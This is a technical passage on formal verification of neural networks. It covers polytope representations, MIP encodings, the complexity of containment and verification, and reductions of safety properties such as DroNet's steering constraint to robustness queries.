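Users join the conditions of a property with "and", which intersects sets. A verifier negates the postcondition, which takes a complement, and checks a proposed counterexample by testing membership. To test whether one linear case of the network reaches one piece of the violation set, it computes the piece's preimage, intersects it with the precondition and checks whether the result is empty. In halfspace form, each of these operations can be done directly or with one linear program. Pushing a set forward through the network requires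 an affine image at every layer and often a convex hull to merge the two cases of a ReLU, and both are slow to compute in halfspace form. A verifier may therefore accept linear inequalities from the user and then compute with zonotopes or star sets.

Lifted form is more general than halfspace form, since a list of rows is a lifted form with no auxiliary variables. But complement and containment are harder to compute in lifted form, and a verifier needs one or the other to check a set of acceptable outputs.

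### How solvers use the rows

The toy network needed one linear program for each pairing of a linear case with a violation piece. Solvers that handle many cases together keep a variable for each neuron. Isac and colleagues describe such an encoding, with equations for the affine layers, bounds on the variables, and a separate list of ReLU constraints. For a neuron with input z and output h, they add the variable a = h − z, which is never negative. The active case is then z ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0, and the inactive case is z ≤ 0 and h ≤ 0. A split therefore changes only bounds, which makes the solver faster in practice.

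SMT solvers are based on DPLL modulo theories, the splitting method from the second section. They treat each row as an atom, a statement they can assert or deny.

When the asserted rows have no common solution, there is a short proof. Farkas' lemma says that Ax ≤ b has no solution exactly when we can multiply its rows by non-negative numbers and add them to get 0 ≤ c for some negative c. In the toy network, let g₁ and g₂ be the outputs of the second hidden layer, so y = g₁ + 2g₂. To prove that y ≤ −1 is impossible, we add four inequalities:

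- y ≤ −1
- −g₁ ≤ 0
- −g₂ ≤ 0, multiplied by 2
- g₁ + 2g₂ − y ≤ 0, which is half of the equation for y

The variables cancel and leave 0 ≤ −1. This proof requires no ReLU splits. When splits are necessary, the proof is a tree with one list of multipliers at each leaf, along with proofs of any bounds the verifier deduced from the ReLUs. Isac and colleagues shortened such proofs by 37% to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark.

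Verifiers that propagate bounds, such as α,β-CROWN, bound the values of the output rows. *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization* (Anh-Nguyen and Huchette, 2022) states the basic task as deciding whether the maximum of c·N(x) over the allowed inputs is at most ξ. This covers violation pieces with a single row, as in robustness verification.

A violation piece with several rows is harder to exclude because different rows may fail on different inputs. Suppose a network computes y₁ = x and y₂ = 1.5 − x for x between 0 and 1.5, and a violation requires y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≥ 1. Each output can reach 1.5, so each row can be satisfied alone. Adding the rows gives y₁ + y₂ ≥ 2, which is impossible because the sum is always 1.5. Splitting the inputs at x = 0.75 also excludes the piece, since the first row fails throughout the lower half and the second fails throughout the upper half.

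Bounds of this kind come from replacing each ReLU with linear inequalities. The triangle around the graph of ReLU, for example, becomes y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ ½(x + 1) when the input x lies between −1 and 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that even the best rows for a whole layer, treating all its neurons jointly, can be too weak. In their example, an affine layer and a ReLU layer turn a square of inputs into a union of three pieces:

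- the triangle u₁ ≥ 0, u₂ ≥ 0, u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1
- the segment from (1, 0) to (2, 0)
- the segment from (0, 1) to (0, 2)

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 on this union. But any convex set containing the union also contains (1, 1), where the value is 0. A verifier that stores one convex set per layer therefore can't prove that the output stays above 0.5, however many rows it uses. Methods that treat any fixed number of layers together have the same limitation. Mao and colleagues show that dividing the input set into smaller polytopes can restore exact bounds.

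### Encoding a union with binary variables

Mixed-integer programming extends linear programming by requiring some variables to be whole numbers. A solver can then choose between the pieces of a union without a separate problem for each one. For pieces A₁x ≤ b₁, …, Aₚx ≤ bₚ, the "big-M" encoding is

For sufficiently large M, the union of the polytopes {x : Aᵢx ≤ bᵢ}, i = 1, …, p, is the set of x that satisfy Aᵢx ≤ bᵢ + M(1 − zᵢ) for each i, for some choice of z₁, …, zₚ with z₁ + … + zₚ = 1 and every zᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

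Exactly one zᵢ equals 1, and the rows of that piece apply in full. Every other row is relaxed by M, a constant large enough that those rows exclude nothing.

The L-shaped region from the first section shows what M does. Both rectangles satisfy 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2. The first also needs x₂ ≤ 1, and the second needs x₁ ≤ 1, so the encoding adds

x₂ ≤ 1 + M(1 − z₁), x₁ ≤ 1 + M(1 − z₂) and z₁ + z₂ = 1.

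With M = 1, this describes the L exactly. With M = ½, choosing the first rectangle imposes x₁ ≤ 1.5 and cuts off the point (2, 1). If the L were a violation set, a verifier using M = ½ could miss a violation and wrongly report that the property holds.

Making M too large is safe in exact arithmetic but slows the solver. Solvers usually begin with a relaxation that lets each zᵢ take any value between 0 and 1. For M = 1, the relaxation of the L is its convex hull, a pentagon with area 3.5. For M = 2 or more, it is the whole square, with area 4, because z₁ = z₂ = ½ allows the corner (2, 2). A huge M also causes rounding problems. If M is a million, an error of one millionth in zᵢ relaxes a row by 1.

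Nested formulas can be encoded without expanding them into DNF first. The formula with k clauses of two alternatives, whose DNF has 2ᵏ pieces, needs only two rows, two binary variables and one equation per clause. For 20 clauses, that is 40 rows, 40 binary variables and 20 equations. The solver may still have to try exponentially many combinations.

A ReLU is itself a union of two pieces. Tsay, Kronqvist and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks*, give its big-M encoding. If the input z lies between L and U, with L negative and U positive, the output h satisfies

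h ≥ z, 0 ≤ h ≤ Uσ and h ≤ z − L(1 − σ), with σ equal to 0 or 1.

Setting σ = 1 gives h = z, and σ = 0 gives h = 0.

The tightest relaxation uses the convex hull of the two pieces, but for one neuron the number of facets can grow exponentially with the number of its non-zero weights. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette therefore add a row only when a candidate solution violates it, and find such a row in little more than n log n steps for a neuron with n inputs. Tsay and colleagues divide each neuron's weighted sum into a few parts with an auxiliary variable for each, which gives relaxations between big-M and the hull. On one set of digit-recognition problems, the solver finished 82 within an hour using big-M and 92 using two parts, and the average time on problems that all versions solved fell from 199 seconds to 27. A tighter relaxation did not always help, since on a larger colour-image network the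 solver finished 40 problems using big-M, 72 using two parts and 35 using four.

Jeroslow and Lowe proved in 1984 which sets these encodings can represent. Using linear inequalities with rational coefficients, auxiliary variables and binary variables, we can represent a non-empty set exactly when it is a finite union of rational polyhedra that all have the same recession cone. The recession cone of a polyhedron is the set of directions in which one can travel forever without leaving it. For a bounded polytope it contains only the zero vector, so every finite union of rational polytopes qualifies. (General integer variables allow some infinite unions too, such as the set of all whole numbers.)

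A common cone is necessary because every choice of binary values that has a solution leaves a polyhedron with the same unbounded directions. These are the unbounded directions of the whole system that don't change the binary variables.

This explains why the ReLU encoding needs L and U. Over all real inputs, the graph of ReLU consists of two rays in different directions, so no encoding with binary variables can represent it. The same holds for the violation set "y₂ ≥ y₁ or y₃ ≥ y₁" until the verifier has bounds on the outputs. The represented sets are also closed, so they include the boundaries that a strict inequality excludes, and the verifier can report a tie as a violation.

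### Whether one polytope contains another

Freund and Orlin study containment for three kinds of set: polyhedra in halfspace form, polyhedra in vertex form and solid balls. This gives nine combinations of an inner and an outer set. They credit Eaves and Freund with polynomial-time methods for six, including all those where the outer set is in halfspace form. They prove that the other three are co-NP-complete:

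- halfspace form inside vertex form
- halfspace form inside a ball
- a ball inside vertex form

A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. If the question is whether one polytope contains another, a corner of the second that lies outside the first is such a proof. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would imply P = NP.

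The proof that it is hard to check whether a polytope in halfspace form lies inside one in vertex form uses the L1 ball. Let P be the set of points x in n dimensions for which every entry of Ax is at most 1 and every coordinate of x is between −1 and 1. Deciding whether P contains a point whose coordinates are all 1 or −1 is NP-complete. The absolute values of the coordinates of a point in P sum to n only if the point has this form. So P contains such a point exactly when P does not fit inside the L1 ball of radius n − ε, for a small enough ε. The ball has 2ⁿ facets but only 2n vertices, so its vertex form is short.

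If both polytopes are in halfspace form, Farkas' lemma reduces checking whether one contains the other to a single linear program. Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019), in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*, show that a nonempty polytope A₁x ≤ b₁ lies inside A₂x ≤ b₂ exactly when there is a matrix Λ with no negative entries such that ΛA₁ = A₂ and Λb₁ ≤ b₂. Each outer inequality then follows from a sum of nonnegative multiples of the inner ones. For example, adding x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, which proves that the unit square satisfies x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3. They note that solving one small linear program for each outer row is often faster.

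*On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem*, by Kulmburg and Althoff, proves that deciding whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-complete, even when the inner zonotope is a cube. A linear program can test whether a single point p is in a zonotope. It finds coefficients for the generators that produce p and make the largest absolute value among them as small as possible. The point is in the zonotope if the resulting value is at most 1. For the hexagon with generators (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the point (3, 0) gives 1.5, so it lies outside. One zonotope contains another if this value is at most 1 at every point of the inner zonotope. The value is a convex function of p, so its maximum occurs at a corner of the inner zonotope, and there may be exponentially many corners to check. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the dimension or the number of generators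 of either zonotope is fixed.

Zonotopes are lifted forms, so containment between lifted forms is at least as hard as containment between zonotopes. Sadraddini and Tedrake give a test that can prove containment but not disprove it. The test searches for a single affine formula that gives, for every point of the inner set, coefficients that place it in the outer set. Finding such a formula requires solving a linear program whose size grows with the number of rows in the two descriptions.

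The test can fail even on two copies of the same set. Suppose one copy of the unit square is given by its inequalities and the other as the weighted averages of its four corners. At each corner, the formula for the weights must put all the weight on that corner. The centre is halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so an affine formula must give those two corners weight ½ each there. But the centre is also halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which requires weight ½ on each of those instead, so no affine formula works.

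Such failures seem to matter less for zonotopes. Sadraddini and Tedrake found only small losses in their examples, and *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* (Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff, 2024) later supported this with a proof about the test's precision.

These results apply directly to postconditions. For a network that copies its input, "every x in P gives an output in Q" means that P is contained in Q. If Q is a list of rows, checking the property takes one linear program per row, whether P is in halfspace form or is a lifted set that a verifier computed. If Q is a zonotope, the problem is co-NP-complete even when P is a box and the network has no ReLUs. As with the auxiliary variables in the previous section, the difficulty arises only when Q describes the acceptable outputs. If Q describes the violations, one linear program is enough in any of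 the four forms.

Checking that a network's outputs always lie in a union of polytopes is hard even if every polytope is a box and the network only copies its input. This follows from 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Let 0 stand for false and 1 for true, and let the precondition be the cube 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1. The clause above is false only when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, so we make the box x₁ ≤ ½, x₂ ≥ ½, x₃ ≤ ½ acceptable, and we do the same for every other clause. A satisfying choice is then a corner of the cube outside all the boxes. Conversely, rounding the coordinates of any point of the cube outside all the boxes gives a satisfying choice. The copying network's outputs therefore all lie in the boxes exactly when the clauses cannot all be satisfied, so checking this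 property is co-NP-complete.

### What "tractable" can mean

Verification is hard even when the input and output sets are each a single convex polytope, because the ReLUs can encode disjunctions. In 2017, Katz and colleagues published a proof, alongside Reluplex, that finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe the inputs and outputs. Sälzer and Lange later repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

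A short reduction from 3-SAT shows why. Let every input lie between 0 and 1, and turn each clause into a row of the precondition. For example, "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" becomes x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ ≥ 1. Setting every input to ½ satisfies all these rows without answering the question, so the network has to detect whether the inputs are whole numbers. Its output is

y = the sum over all i of max(0, xᵢ − ½) + max(0, ½ − xᵢ).

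Each term equals |xᵢ − ½|, so for n inputs y reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. An allowed input with y ≥ n/2 therefore exists exactly when the clauses have a solution. The precondition is one polytope, the violation set adds one output row, and the network has 2n hidden neurons. Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, so deciding whether none exists is co-NP-complete.

This reduction needs a separate input for each Boolean variable. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, by Ferlez and Shoukry, examines the case where the number of inputs is fixed and the number of neurons grows. The constraints are also fixed, with one bounded, full-dimensional polytope of inputs and another of acceptable outputs, both in halfspace form.

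For a network with one hidden layer, the method is simple. Each neuron switches between active and inactive along a hyperplane, and the network is affine on each region between the hyperplanes. With h neurons and n inputs, there are at most

C(h, 0) + C(h, 1) + … + C(h, n) regions.

When n is fixed, an algorithm can list these regions in polynomial time, then solve one linear program for each output row on each region. For 100 neurons, the bound is 5,051 regions with two inputs, about 79 million with five and about 19 trillion with ten. Doubling the number of neurons roughly quadruples the bound for two inputs but multiplies it by more than a thousand for ten. The running time also grows with the number of output rows, so a postcondition with exponentially many facets would be slow to check even for a small network.

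The second architecture is the two-level lattice network, which computes the maximum of several minimums of affine functions. Its regions come from the hyperplanes where two of these functions are equal, and the number of regions is again polynomial when the number of inputs is fixed. Ferlez and Shoukry warn that this result measures difficulty by the network's size rather than by the complexity of the function it computes. Some deep networks have exponentially many affine pieces for their size, and an equivalent lattice network would have to be exponentially larger.

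*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extends the positive result to every ReLU network of fixed depth. If both sets are polyhedra in halfspace form, enumerating regions takes time proportional to w^((ℓ − 1)n) times a polynomial in the length of the input. Here w is the largest number of neurons in a layer, ℓ is the number of layers including the output layer, and n is the number of inputs.

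They also prove that this method is close to the best possible. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time, the exponent must grow in proportion to the number of inputs. The proof uses the problem of finding k mutually connected nodes in a graph, each of a different colour. Each input of the network selects a node of one colour, and the output reaches a certain maximum only if the selected nodes are all connected to each other.

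Their work also links verification to zonotope containment. A network with one hidden layer and no constants computes

f(x) = Σ max(0, aᵢ·x) − Σ max(0, bⱼ·x),

once we absorb the size of each output weight into aᵢ or bⱼ. The first sum is the extent, in the direction x, of a zonotope made of all sums of the aᵢ with coefficients between 0 and 1. The second is the extent of the matching zonotope for the bⱼ. If f is positive at some x, the first zonotope reaches farther in that direction and does not fit inside the second. If it doesn't fit, such a direction exists. Checking the single output row f(x) ≤ 0 over all inputs is therefore the same problem as zonotope containment.

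These worst-case results limit what "tractable" can mean for unions of polytopes, but they don't predict how long a particular verifier will take on a trained network. Polynomial guarantees exist for a shallow network with few inputs and a short list of rows. They are useless for a 784-pixel image, where success depends on avoiding checking most of the cases.

### Two senses of "canonical"

Halfspace form is canonical in the sense that it is customary, but not in the sense that each set has exactly one description. The rows x₁ ≤ 1 and 2x₁ ≤ 2 describe the same halfspace, and a list can include redundant rows. Ferlez and Shoukry explicitly allow for this in their definition of halfspace form.

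To test whether a row a·x ≤ b is redundant, we maximise a·x subject to the other rows. If the maximum is at most b, we can delete the row. We have to delete rows one at a time, because if x₁ ≤ 1 appears twice, either copy is redundant while the other remains, but deleting both can change the set.

When no redundant rows remain, a full-dimensional polytope has exactly one row for each facet, and the facet's hyperplane determines that row up to multiplication by a positive number. If we also scale each row so that its first non-zero coefficient is 1 or −1, and sort the rows, the description is unique.

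Flat polytopes need more care because their inequalities are not unique. The segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0) satisfies y = 0 and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, but we could replace x ≤ 1 with x + 5y ≤ 1 or any of infinitely many other rows. We can remove this freedom by fixing a standard set of equations and using them to simplify the inequalities.

Vertex form has a simpler uniqueness property than halfspace form, so uniqueness is not a reason to prefer halfspace form. A polytope's vertices are unique apart from their order, even when the polytope is flat, and they need no scaling.

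A union of polytopes may have no natural decomposition in either form. For example, we can divide the L-shaped region into two rectangles with a horizontal or vertical cut, or cover it with two overlapping rectangles. Even deciding whether two unions describe the same set is co-NP-complete, because it includes checking whether a union of boxes equals the whole cube, as in the 3-SAT construction above.

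## Reducing a polytope constraint to a standard robustness question

If a polytope is written as Az ≤ b, a small neural network can test whether a point belongs to it, because a ReLU layer with weights A and biases −b computes how much the point violates each inequality. In 2021, Shriver and colleagues used this fact to rewrite properties made of linear inequalities as robustness questions.

Shriver and colleagues wanted to use adversarial attacks to find violations of properties other than robustness. An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a classifier change its answer. Attacks run on very large networks, but they search only for violations of robustness. DroNet, a network that steers a drone from camera images, has more than 475,000 neurons. Attacks can handle a network of that size, but existing verifiers either failed to run on it or could not finish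 in a reasonable time. However, one natural safety property for DroNet links the steering angle to the predicted probability of a collision, which is not a robustness property. Shriver and colleagues therefore modified the network so that unmodified attacks could search for violations of such properties.

### Three assumptions and one target

The reduction assumes, as stated in the first section, that the input constraints and the output constraints each form a union of convex polytopes, and that each polytope is a conjunction of linear inequalities. An inequality may also relate inputs to outputs.

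Every problem that the reduction produces has the same form. Its network N″ takes n inputs between 0 and 1 and gives two outputs, and the property is

for all t in [0, 1]ⁿ, N″(t)₀ > N″(t)₁.

Output 0 is the score for "no violation" and output 1 the score for "violation". The cube [0, 1]ⁿ is the set of points whose coordinates are all within ½ of those of its centre, (½, …, ½). The property is therefore local robustness around that centre, which is the kind of problem attacks take as input.

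### From a formula to rows

The algorithm negates the property, converts the result to DNF and creates a separate problem for each bracket. It then rewrites every inequality in the bracket:

1. Swap the sides where necessary, so that ≥ becomes ≤ and > becomes <.
2. Move the variables to the left and the constants to the right.
3. If the inequality is strict, lower the constant to the next smaller number that the computer can represent, and change < to ≤.
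4. Store the coefficients as a row of A and the constant as an entry of b.

The throttle controller from the second section must never request more throttle than the driver did, so a violation is y > x. The first two steps turn this into x < y and then x − y < 0. The third gives x − y ≤ −δ, where δ is the smallest positive machine number. The row is (−1, 1), with the columns in the order (y, x).

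### The prefix and suffix layers

The algorithm adds a layer in front of the original network, called the prefix, which maps the cube to a box containing every input that the bracket allows. If input i ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ, the prefix computes

xᵢ = lᵢ + (uᵢ − lᵢ)tᵢ.

For an image c whose pixels may each change by up to 0.1, the prefix computes xᵢ = cᵢ − 0.1 + 0.2tᵢ, with each tᵢ between 0 and 1. The prefix never produces a point outside the box, so the algorithm can drop the rows that only bound a single input.

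The original network then computes N(x). The construction also copies x past the network, so that the last layers, called the suffix, receive the combined vector z = (N(x), x). The suffix has two layers:

- The hidden layer computes ReLU(Az − b), with one neuron for each row. A neuron is zero if z satisfies its row, and otherwise it equals the amount by which z exceeds the row's constant.
- The output layer adds these neurons to give output 0, and sets output 1 to the constant 0.

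The sum is zero exactly when z satisfies every row, which means x and N(x) violate the original property. Since the sum is never negative, a violation always appears as a tie between the two outputs. A tool that resolves ties in favour of the first label would miss every violation, so it has to count ties as violations. Shriver and colleagues did this for TensorFuzz, a tool that tries randomly generated inputs, by adding a check for N″(t)₀ ≤ N″(t)₁.

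The toy network from the first section shows the whole construction. Its inputs lie between 1 and 2, and one piece of its violation set is y ≥ 1.5. The prefix computes x₁ = 1 + t₁ and x₂ = 1 + t₂, and the suffix has the single row −y ≤ −1.5. Together they give

N″(t)₀ = max(0, 1.5 − 2·max(0, t₁ − t₂)).

At t = (0.6, 0.4) this equals 1.1. The gradient shows that raising t₁ and lowering t₂ reduces it, and it reaches zero at t = (1, 0). The prefix maps that point to x = (2, 1), the counterexample we found earlier. But where t₁ < t₂, the output is constant at 1.5, so the gradient is zero and an attack has no direction to follow. An attack that starts there can fail even though a violation exists, so random restarts help.

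### The DroNet property

DroNet takes a grayscale image of 200 by 200 pixels, each between 0 and 1. It predicts a steering angle S, in degrees, and a probability of collision P. The property is that if P ≤ 0.1, then S lies between −5 and 5. The condition on P comes after "if", but it concerns an output, so it belongs to the postcondition: "P > 0.1, or −5 ≤ S ≤ 5". The negation is

P ≤ 0.1 and (S < −5 or S > 5),

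which has two pieces in DNF. Each piece also includes 80,000 bounds on the pixels, but the prefix takes care of these. Its weights are all 1 and its biases are all 0, since the pixels already range from 0 to 1.

Apart from the small adjustment for strict inequalities, the first piece is P ≤ 0.1 and S ≤ −5, with hidden neurons ReLU(P − 0.1) and ReLU(S + 5). The second piece is P ≤ 0.1 and −S ≤ −5, with hidden neurons ReLU(P − 0.1) and ReLU(5 − S).

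| Output (P, S) | Sum for the first piece | Sum for the second piece | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, −7) | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 12 = 12 | Violation |
| (0.05, 2) | 0 + 7 = 7 | 0 + 3 = 3 | Acceptable |
| (0.05, 7) | 0 + 12 = 12 | 0 + 0 = 0 | Violation |
| (0.3, −7) | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 | 0.2 + 12 = 12.2 | Acceptable |

The last output is acceptable because the property allows sharp turns when a collision is more likely.

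These sums add a probability to an angle, so their size depends on the units. Rewriting the first row as 100P ≤ 10 would leave the set unchanged but multiply that row's contribution to the sum by 100. Whether a gradient-based attack succeeds may therefore depend on the scaling.

### Proof of equivalence

Shriver and colleagues prove that the original property holds exactly when all the reduced properties hold. The proof has two directions.

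Suppose an input x breaks the original property. Then x and N(x) satisfy every inequality in at least one bracket of the DNF. Since x lies in that bracket's box, the prefix maps some t in the cube to x. Every hidden neuron in the suffix is zero at t, so both outputs are zero and t breaks the reduced property.

Suppose some t violates a reduced property. Then the sum is at most zero, and since none of its terms is negative, they are all zero. The input x that the prefix computes from t, together with N(x), therefore satisfies every row in the suffix. It also satisfies the bounds that the algorithm dropped, because the prefix enforces them. The whole bracket holds, so x violates the original property.

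The proof assumes only that N is a function, so the reduction also works for networks with sigmoids or other curved activation functions. The box doesn't have to be the smallest possible, as long as the suffix keeps every row that the box does not enforce.

The published version has gaps in two special cases. The first is an input with a fixed value, where the prefix can't be inverted by dividing by uᵢ − lᵢ because the difference is zero. The conclusion still holds, because every tᵢ then gives the correct value. The second is a bracket with contradictory bounds, such as x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 0, which DNF can easily produce. The prefix formula then gives x = 1 − t, which takes every value from 0 to 1. If the algorithm has dropped both bounds, the suffix can indicate a violation in a piece that contains no points. An implementation must discard such pieces first or keep the rows for those bounds.

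### Using the reduction in verifiers

A verifier can also work on the reduced problem, and linear bounds on the suffix can prove that a piece with several rows is out of reach. In the previous section's example, y₁ = x and y₂ = 1.5 − x for x between 0 and 1.5, bounding each output separately could not rule out a violation with both outputs at least 1. The suffix computes

max(0, 1 − y₁) + max(0, 1 − y₂) = max(0, 1 − x) + max(0, x − 0.5).

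Since max(0, v) is at least v, the sum is at least (1 − x) + (x − 0.5) = 0.5, so no violation exists. In general, max(0, v) ≥ λv for any λ between 0 and 1. A verifier can choose one such λ for each row and check whether the weighted sum of the excesses stays positive. These weights play the same role as the multipliers in Farkas' lemma.

*DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) applies a variant of the reduction to verifiers. This variant leaves the input constraints in the precondition and adds only a suffix, whose matrix has columns only for the outputs. The throttle row x − y ≤ −δ doesn't fit because it involves both an input and an output. But the network no longer needs a path that carries x around it, which helps because several verifiers accept only networks with a single path.

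The final property can also vary by verifier. MIPVerify requires robustness properties, while Reluplex requires reachability properties. According to the DNNV documentation, the reachability property is that output 0 is always greater than 0.

Shriver and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies pictures of clothing. If it labels a picture "coat", then "pullover" must not score lower than "sneaker". With ten labels, the violation set is one polytope with nine rows that require "coat" to score at least as high as each other label, and a tenth that requires "pullover" to score lower than "sneaker". To check this property directly with Neurify, a user would have to write new code and recompile the verifier, and MIPVerify could not accept the property. The reduction turns it into an ordinary robustness question that both tools accept.

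### Strict inequalities

Negating S ≥ −5 gives S < −5. The suffix can only test "≤", so the algorithm lowers the constant to the next machine number. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number below −5 is about −5.0000005, so the row becomes S ≤ −5.0000005. If S is a 32-bit number, this is equivalent to S < −5 because S can't lie between the two constants.

The two rows differ over the real numbers. An output of −5.0000002 violates the property but does not satisfy the new row, so the reduced problem misses this violation. Shriver and colleagues concede that a real number has no next smaller real number, and rely on the fact that standard floating-point formats do have a next smaller number. Their argument also requires the left-hand side of each row to be a floating-point number. This is true for a single output, but the exact sum of two outputs can fall between neighbouring floating-point numbers.

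These gaps matter for proofs because many verifiers treat a network as a function on the real numbers. If such a verifier finds no violation of the adjusted row, it has not checked the outputs in the gap. The safe choice is to change < to ≤ and keep the constant. This adds boundary points to the violation set and removes nothing, so a proof that the network never reaches the larger set also covers the original one.

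The disadvantage is that boundary points can cause false alarms. An angle of exactly −5 is acceptable, but it satisfies S ≤ −5. DNNV runs the network on each reported counterexample and checks the result against the property. Such a check would reject this point if it used the original strict inequality, but it would not make a proof possible. Suppose we require the toy network to satisfy y ≥ 0, which it always does. The relaxed violation set is y ≤ 0, and the network outputs exactly 0 whenever x₁ ≤ x₂, so a verifier can never prove the property from the relaxed version. With the lowered constant, it can show that y ≤ −δ is impossible, which over the reals proves the slightly weaker statement y > −δ.

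Lowering the constant is better for a falsifier, because in exact arithmetic every point that satisfies the adjusted row also satisfies the strict one.

### Input constraints other than boxes

The prefix needs finite bounds on every input. The published pseudocode looks for them by taking the input constraints one at a time and finding the smallest and largest value that each constraint allows for each variable. This works for boxes, but it fails on the triangle

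x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, x + y ≤ 1.

The first two constraints give lower bounds of 0. The third, taken alone, gives no upper bound on x, because y could be any negative number, and likewise gives none on y. The prefix would therefore need infinite weights, even though the triangle fits in the unit square.

Considering all the constraints together solves the problem. For n inputs, solving 2n linear programs gives the smallest and largest value of each coordinate, and these values define the smallest box around the polytope. Shriver and colleagues describe their prefix as using this box, and their proof assumes it, so the error is in the pseudocode.

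A faster method combines each constraint with the bounds found so far. In the triangle, x + y ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0 give x ≤ 1 without a linear program. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses such updates inside a verifier, shrinking the input box with linear constraints that arise during the proof. The resulting box can be larger than necessary. For example, if x and y lie between 0 and 1, with x + y ≤ 1 and x ≤ y, then x is at most ½, but each constraint on its own, combined with the bounds, still allows x = 1.

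A loose box keeps the reduction correct but makes it harder for an attack to find a violation. Even the smallest box can lie mostly outside the precondition. In n dimensions, the set of points with every xᵢ ≥ 0 and Σxᵢ ≤ 1 fills only 1/n! of the unit cube, or about one part in 3.6 million for ten inputs. An attack that starts at a random point of the cube would almost certainly be outside the precondition and have to reach it as well as find a violation.

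The published tool, DNNF, avoids these difficulties by accepting only unions of boxes. Shriver and colleagues chose this restriction for convenience, because boxes were enough for most published properties.

For some preconditions, a different prefix would work better than rows. One is the uniform change in brightness from the fourth section, where all 784 pixels change by the same amount, up to ε. Its 783 equations become 1,566 rows. The two neurons for each equation add up to the absolute value of its error, so the total is zero only if all 783 equations hold exactly. An attack that moves the pixels independently has almost no chance of achieving this. But a prefix with a single input t between 0 and 1 could compute

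xᵢ = cᵢ + ε(2t − 1) for every pixel,

which produces exactly the allowed images and needs no rows at all. The same construction works for any zonotope, since a zonotope is an affine image of a cube. The generators become the weights of the prefix, just as the rows of A become the weights of the suffix.

### Folding a formula into a single output

Researchers were encoding properties as extra layers before 2021. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) notes that Reluplex's file format already stored the property as layers at the end of the network. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) had reduced any Boolean formula over linear output inequalities to the sign of one number. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) replaces each inequality c·y > b with the quantity c·y − b, each "or"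 with a maximum, and each "and" with a minimum. The property holds if the final output is positive for every allowed input.

For DroNet, this output is

max(P − 0.1, min(S + 5, 5 − S)).

At (0.05, −7) the output is −0.05, so this input is a violation. The outputs at (0.05, 2) and (0.3, −7) are 3 and 0.2, so those inputs are not. One network now covers both pieces of the violation set. A maximum needs no new kind of neuron, because max(u, v) = u + max(0, v − u). Bunel and colleagues also count an input as a counterexample when the output is exactly zero, which relaxes the strict inequalities in the negated property.

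Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, fold an "or" into one output by adding ReLUs. They start from the condition "y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃", introduce the neurons

t₁ = ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and t₂ = ReLU(y₂ − y₃),

and set z₁ = t₁ + t₂. The sum is positive exactly when at least one of the two inequalities holds. For the scores (1, 2, 3), it is 1 + 0 = 1, and for (3, 2, 4) it is 0.

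The arithmetic is the same as in the DNNF suffix, but the interpretation is the opposite. A sum of ReLUs is positive when at least one strict inequality holds, and zero when all the opposite inequalities hold. Elboher and colleagues look for inputs where the sum is positive, which encodes an "or", while Shriver and colleagues look for inputs where it is zero, which encodes an "and". For a classifier of ten digits, the first approach can combine the nine ways of violating robustness in one query, while the second creates nine problems with one row each.

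Elboher and colleagues need a single output because their method replaces the network with a smaller one whose output is never lower. If the smaller network's output never exceeds a limit, the original network's output doesn't either. They report that encoding the formula typically takes a negligible number of neurons compared with the size of the network.

Folding can avoid an exponential number of problems. For the second section's formula with 20 clauses of two alternatives, DNNF would build 1,048,576 networks. With maxima and minima, one network is enough, and it needs only 39 pairwise comparisons, 20 for the clauses and 19 to combine them. But the choices between alternatives remain as ReLUs inside the network, and a verifier may have to split them. As Bunel and colleagues say, the conversion doesn't make the problem easier to solve, but it lets one procedure handle complex properties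 without separate queries.

The two encodings also give an attack different information. At most points, the gradient of a maximum or minimum depends on only one inequality, while the gradient of a sum of ReLUs includes every inequality that the current point fails to satisfy. But the output of Bunel and colleagues continues to fall inside the violation set, so it measures how serious a violation is. When the property holds, the lowest value of that output is the margin of safety. The DNNF sum is zero throughout the violation set, so it can't be used to rank violations.

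### Joining several networks

Some properties compare networks. For example, an engineer who stores a network's weights in fewer bits to save memory may want to know that its outputs have hardly changed. Shriver and colleagues handle such properties by joining the networks side by side, as in the second section, and applying the reduction to the combined network. Each layer's weight matrix contains the two networks' matrices in separate blocks, with zeros elsewhere, so neither network affects the other. If both must receive the same input, we can either add the equations xᵢ = x′ᵢ or feed one copy of x to both. Feeding one copy to both is better for an attack, because the attack then doesn't have to satisfy those equations.

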